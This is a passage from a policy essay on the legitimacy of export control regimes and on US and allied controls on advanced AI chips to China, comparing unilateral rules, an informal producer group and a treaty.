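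One reason outsiders accept suppliers' rules is convenience, since the EU offers a ready-made list that customs officers and exporters elsewhere already know. The United States and the EU also run training programmes that encourage governments to use the regimes' standards.

Governments may also accept the rules because they hope to gain technology or membership. When Brazil joined the missile regime, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the country had obtained "a passport" to technologies mastered by other countries. According to research cited by Beck, Hungary and Poland developed nuclear export controls partly because they wanted to join the EU and gain access to Western markets. Pakistan applied to join the NSG in 2016, so it had a reason to show that its controls met the group's standards.

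Western governments have cited studies that found that countries with export controls tend to trade more in high-technology goods. This may be because controls reassure suppliers. But countries with advanced industries also have more goods to control and more officials to control them, so the correlation would probably exist even if controls brought no extra trade.

Sometimes the motive looks more like fear of punishment. In early 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed stricter licensing for countries through which buyers diverted sensitive goods. The United Arab Emirates, a major trading hub for Iran, passed an export-control law that August. The Emirates also had obligations under Resolution 1540, but these had already existed for three years.

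It would be easier to tell that a government accepts the rules if it kept its copy of the list up to date without a reward and turned down profitable sales because of the list. A government can use the lists without accepting the suppliers' authority to write them. China, for example, told the UN that it values the regimes' lists and draws on them in its own controls, but in the same statement it denied that the regimes' members alone should decide what goes on them.

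### Protest or non-compliance?

States that question the regimes' legitimacy have so far protested the rules more than they have defied them. SIPRI found few if any signs that the UN resolutions had harmed the regimes' practical work. China continued to participate in the NSG, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine damaged cooperation far more than the dispute over peaceful uses did.

Outsiders' objections have caused some smaller problems. Brockmann reports that the NSG has found it difficult to work formally with the IAEA, partly because some IAEA members outside the group have reservations. Egypt refuses to let suppliers make nuclear cooperation conditional on an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the agency's inspectors wider access. Beck also thought resentment made some emerging suppliers hesitant to adopt export controls at all.

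It is harder to find a dangerous sale that a government made because it thought the rules were unfair. Beck accused China of sending sensitive technology to Iran, Pakistan and North Korea after promising to follow the missile regime's rules. But China had commercial and strategic reasons to make these sales, and might well have made them even if it had helped to write the rules. Beck also observed that the loudest critics of the regimes were often countries seeking technology for weapons programmes. Presumably they objected mainly because the controls made that technology harder to get.

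SIPRI warns that emerging economies may stop taking part in training programmes and become less willing to adopt the export control regimes' standards. Their reluctance would matter more than it would have when a few suppliers held most of the technology, because more countries are learning to make dual-use goods.

### Do universal treaties avoid the charge?

Universal membership does not by itself make a treaty fair. Almost every state belongs to the NPT, but the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them. India has refused to join for this reason. The Arms Trade Treaty applies the same rules to all its parties, but India still complained that it favoured exporters.

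The Chemical Weapons Convention draws much less criticism as discriminatory, because it bans the weapons for everyone and its parties agreed on the schedules of chemicals themselves. Pakistan acknowledges this difference, complaining that the other treaties let national governments and suppliers choose which items to control. Parties still argue over Article XI and individual sales, and the convention itself restricts trade with states that have not joined.

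China wants states to explore creating a universal body under the UN General Assembly to discuss common export rules and control lists. Pakistan proposes adding a UN mechanism to review export refusals. Russia, a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, has suggested replacing part of that political arrangement with a binding global treaty. Its deputy foreign minister called for expert talks on the treaty in October 2021, but Alberque and Wright found little enthusiasm among the other members.

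Australia warns that opening the regimes' discussions to all states would admit some that are seeking weapons of mass destruction. Members would then share less intelligence, and licensing officials, knowing less about buyers, might refuse more legitimate sales. The argument is convincing for intelligence about particular buyers but weaker for the control lists, which are public once members have agreed on them.

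The regimes could give outsiders a say in the lists without admitting them to the confidential meetings. China has proposed that the regimes explain their reasons when they tighten controls and ask other states for their views, and SIPRI recommends more opportunities for non-members to contribute. Neither proposal requires a treaty. A fertilizer company's government could then object to a proposed limit on reactor vessels before it took effect, though the supplier would still decide whether to sell. But consultation would not address Cuba's complaint about the American embargo or China's about American semiconductor controls, because the regimes did not make those decisions.

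## Which form suits controls on AI chips?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It also restricts the equipment for making those chips, as do a few allies. No treaty covers these goods, and Russia has reportedly kept the newest chips off the Wassenaar list. The controls therefore rest on national rules and a few loose understandings between governments.

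Very few firms make these goods. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Their memory comes mostly from South Korea. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms make other essential tools. China is the main target of the controls, but it is also a huge market and a producer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Huawei's Ascend processors are probably the most widely deployed Chinese AI chips.

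### The 2022 threshold and the chips that avoided it

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required exporters to get a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and some chipmaking equipment. The bureau acted alone, without waiting for a regime decision.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, a chip needed a licence if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

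Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed*, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600. Late in 2022 Nvidia produced the A800 for Chinese customers. It differed from the A100 only in its link speed, which was 400, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023). Nvidia then adapted its newer H100 in the same way and called the result the H800.

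| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 16,000 | Over 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 16,000 | Under 600 | No | Yes |

SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, and thought the chips performed almost as well as the originals in practice.

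In a correction announced on 17 October 2023, the bureau dropped the link-speed criterion, so any chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 also needed one if its density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. For example, a chip that scored 2,400 on 400 square millimetres had a density of 6 and needed a licence. If the same score was spread over 600 square millimetres, the density was 4 and, according to Simpson Thacher (2023), a law firm, the exporter had to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

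Dropping the link-speed criterion was enough to catch the A800 and H800, because both chips score above 4,800. American officials said the density criterion would catch them, according to Export Compliance Daily. Nvidia then designed the H20, L20 and L2 for China, and SemiAnalysis described these chips as right at the new limits.

The corrected rule took effect on 17 November 2023, 406 days after the original announcement, although Nvidia reported that officials had applied it to Nvidia's chips from late October. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 407 days to agree on listing the Novichoks. The comparison is rough, since the chips that exposed the gap appeared only some weeks after the first rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security had no foreign veto to overcome. However, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it had to work through 43 public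 comments and consult its industry advisers on a new performance measure. Defining the right threshold can evidently take a year even when one government decides alone.

### How allies joined

American controls on chipmaking equipment would have achieved less if Dutch and Japanese firms had kept selling theirs. On 27 January 2023, officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington. They did not publish its terms and at first would not discuss it. In March, the Dutch trade minister wrote to parliament, without naming China or ASML, that the Netherlands would restrict more equipment. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September, about six and seven months after the meeting.

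Chinese chipmakers had time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, although ASML said much of this came from older orders.

The United States also offered an incentive. In September 2024 it created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which covers items such as quantum computers and some chipmaking tools. If a country has adopted equivalent controls on an item, firms can send that item there without an American licence. The other country does not have to sign anything, but the United States alone decides whether that country's controls are equivalent.

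The United States backed the inducement with a threat. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology or tools. CSET reports that TSMC had to stop making Huawei's chips in 2020 after the Bureau of Industry and Security applied such a rule to Huawei. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this authority to more chipmaking equipment. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

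The most ambitious American scheme, the AI diffusion rule, lasted four months. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that countries and companies could receive large numbers of chips under the rule if they accepted safety and security conditions. Most countries outside a small group of close partners would have faced limits. Industry and allied governments protested. On 13 May, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

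### Licences for sales to China

The Trump administration has also changed its policy on exports to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and in July it said it would grant licences. That November it suspended for a year a rule that had extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce with Beijing and began about six weeks after the rule took effect.

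The administration went further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications to sell China the H200, a successor to the H100 with about the same performance score. Until then, the administration had presumed that it would refuse these licences. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if they score below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 16,000, more than three times the threshold at which a chip needs a licence.

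The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Sales of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, but that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was building up its own industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

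### Renting chips instead of buying them

CoCom could keep a machine tool out of the Soviet Union by stopping the shipment. But a Chinese company can rent time on AI chips in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre and use them over the internet, so no controlled item crosses China's border.

The United States tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for any advanced chip it knows will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined performance score of 12 million. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo.

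The limit of 12 million is the combined score of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese firm reaches 11.2 million and stays below the limit. If two linked data centres each provide 400, the rule adds their scores, and the total of 12.8 million exceeds the limit. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

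American exporters already needed licences to send these chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely to divert chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are mostly exempt. The rule also sets new terms for the United Arab Emirates and formally repeals the AI diffusion rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

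### Congress and the talks with Beijing

Some members of Congress want tighter controls and more say over them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips directly, rather than through controls on the chips themselves. That month a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Bills that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027. But Michael McCaul, a senior Republican, expects both parties in the next Congress to support chip legislation, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

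The talks between Washington and Beijing concern AI itself more than chips. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's term for advanced AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said it would include an exchange of methods for testing models and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

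Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they left their dispute over chips unresolved. The channel and the military pledge look like political commitments, since neither government has described them as a treaty.

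### Three options

The United States and its allies could keep relying on US rules that apply abroad, form an informal group of producing states, or seek a treaty that includes China. The table compares these options on the five claimed advantages of political commitments and the two drawbacks.

| Test | American rules with reach abroad | Group of producing states | Treaty that includes China |
|---|---|---|---|
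| No ratification | Yes, an agency can issue them | Yes, but some members may need new laws on remote access | No |
| Quick list revision | Possible, though the 2023 correction took over a year | Probably months, as each member changes its own rules | Only with voting on a technical annex |
| Confidentiality | Public rules, private licensing data | Good if the group stays small | Poor for intelligence about Chinese buyers |
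| Flexible membership | No members, but easy to add or exempt countries | Good, and could include Taiwan | China would need a seat, and Taiwan's would be in dispute |
| Deniability | Little for Washington, some for its allies | Good, as in 2023 | Little |
| Durability | The basic control has lasted, but its terms keep changing | Uncertain, given the value of Chinese sales | Uncertain, and dependent on verification |
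| Legitimacy | Low | Somewhat higher among allies, low in China | Potentially the highest |

### American rules that reach abroad

Defenders of the American rules stress speed. The bureau argued in 2023 that delaying the first rules by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile key equipment and components, but said it shared concerns about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. The November 2026 rule describes its control on data centres as "a logical extension of existing controls".

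The argument has become more urgent as AI companies use AI to build the next generation of models. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Anthropic, an American AI company, and others who favour strict controls think the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in computing, and could safely slow its own development only if China slowed too. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others reply that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to supply itself and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

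Rhodium estimated how much more computing the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, including what they rent abroad. In its "transactional" scenario, Chinese firms can rent computing from American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces controls on rental and smuggling and ends H200 sales.

| American policy | China's own chip production grows slowly | China's own chip production grows quickly |
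|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Strict | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

On these figures, strict controls help in either case, but much less if Chinese factories do well. A group of allies could affect how well the factories do more than American chip rules can, because the factories still want foreign equipment. The figures are projections from one firm, Rhodium, which expects American policy to fall between the two scenarios.

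American rules depend on one government's willingness to enforce them. Rhodium describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. The department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, after the affair became public. The department did not write the November rule, which the bureau attributed to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A binding agreement with allies would at least have given other governments standing to complain about lax enforcement.

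The United States has required a licence to send China the best chips for four years, through a change of president. Its policy on granting those licences has been much less stable. Beijing can influence that policy because it controls supplies that American industry needs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures over the November rule. China's suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire that month. The Soviet Union had far less economic leverage over the United States in CoCom's day.

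Other governments have little say in the American rules, but some have adapted to them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States has threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, so the disclosure requirement is weak evidence that Malaysia accepts the rules as legitimate. The reach of American law abroad may also suit an ally that fears Chinese retaliation, since its ministers can tell Beijing that their companies are obeying it.

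### A group of producing states

The argument for an informal group is that the countries that matter already agree on most things. The Spanish diplomat Gonzalo de Salazar Serantes, who made the Elcano Royal Institute's proposal for a like-minded group, has attended more than 30 regime plenaries. He says heads of delegation spend almost half their time negotiating a two-page public statement. A few chip-producing countries could avoid this by not publishing a statement.

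Ford likewise wants to supplement the existing regimes with like-minded "sub-regimes". He would also base controls on the destination country as well as the type of item. CoCom did this, and his account of its treatment of China shows how flexible the method is. Before 1972 the rules were tougher on China than on the Soviet Union. After Washington's opening to Beijing, the rules for China became as strict as those for the Soviet Union and then looser, and in 1985 Western governments simplified their procedures for exports to China. CoCom's members could make these changes without amending a treaty, but the changes also show how quickly controls on a country can weaken when members want better relations with that country.

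A political commitment could include Taiwan more easily than a treaty could, an advantage it did not have in the earlier cases. TSMC's cooperation is essential, but most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan would be hard to admit to a new treaty. An informal group could simply invite Taiwanese officials. Treaties can get around the problem, as when Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", but that took years of negotiation and happened only after China had joined.

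A looser grouping already exists. In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and others signed the Pax Silica declaration, a political commitment to secure the AI supply chain. The declaration has no control list. Less than a year later, the United States put Singapore under a new licence requirement, so signing evidently did not guarantee easier access to American chips.

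The main danger to such a group would be the value of the Chinese market. If ASML or a Japanese toolmaker stood to lose a large share of its sales, its government would have a strong reason to interpret the rules loosely, and the other members would have no alternative supplier. Verdier's model predicts that informal cooperation will fail in this situation. The Dutch and Japanese controls have nevertheless lasted more than three years, though they operate under the threat of American rules, and it is unclear whether they would survive without that threat.

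Salazar Serantes argues that a small group works better when a treaty already sets a minimum standard, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for the Australia Group. No treaty forbids training an AI model, so members would have to agree among themselves on which uses were dangerous. He also warns that excluded suppliers may build a parallel market. Huawei could sell its own AI chips to countries the group refused to supply, if it could make enough of them.

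A political commitment would also lose some of its advantage of avoiding parliament if it covered remote access to chips. Export-control laws generally cover goods, software and technology, and renting out time on a computer may not involve sending any of these across a border. Members could agree on a common limit at a meeting, but some would probably need new legislation to apply it to their own cloud companies. The United States avoids this problem by attaching conditions to the chips. Other governments can do the same only if they also have authority over the chips.

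### A treaty that includes China

Supporters of a treaty with China want very different things from it. China has proposed universal rules on technology exports in general, which would give it a say in the control lists and a stronger case against refusals. The United States has no obvious reason to agree, because it would be negotiating away the controls it now imposes on China. Salazar Serantes considers universal membership unfeasible under any circumstances.

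Some AI safety researchers want a treaty that limits both the United States and China. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement under which the two countries would lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training. The agreement's aim is to prevent anyone from building a superintelligent AI before it is safe to do so. The coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. These controls would help to verify compliance with a limit that bound the United States as well as China.

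Ford notes that Washington and Moscow, though rivals, drafted the NPT together. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep large amounts of computing power away from terrorists or hostile third countries. But that would not settle how much computing power China itself should have, which is what the present controls are about.

A treaty of this kind would do worst on convenience. It would need the US Senate's approval. Its technical limits would need a quick amendment procedure, because chips improve fast and, as the A800 showed, designers can work around a numerical limit. Members could not share intelligence about Chinese smuggling networks in meetings that Chinese officials attended. They would also have to let inspectors into data centres that hold valuable commercial and military secrets. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power, but inspectors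 would still need to find out what the chips were being used for.

These drawbacks matter less if the aim is mutual restraint, because neither American rules nor a group of allies can limit what China does with chips it makes itself. The agreements of September and November are a small step toward mutual restraint. But in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. As long as that is Washington's main aim, China has little reason to sign a treaty that would keep it behind.
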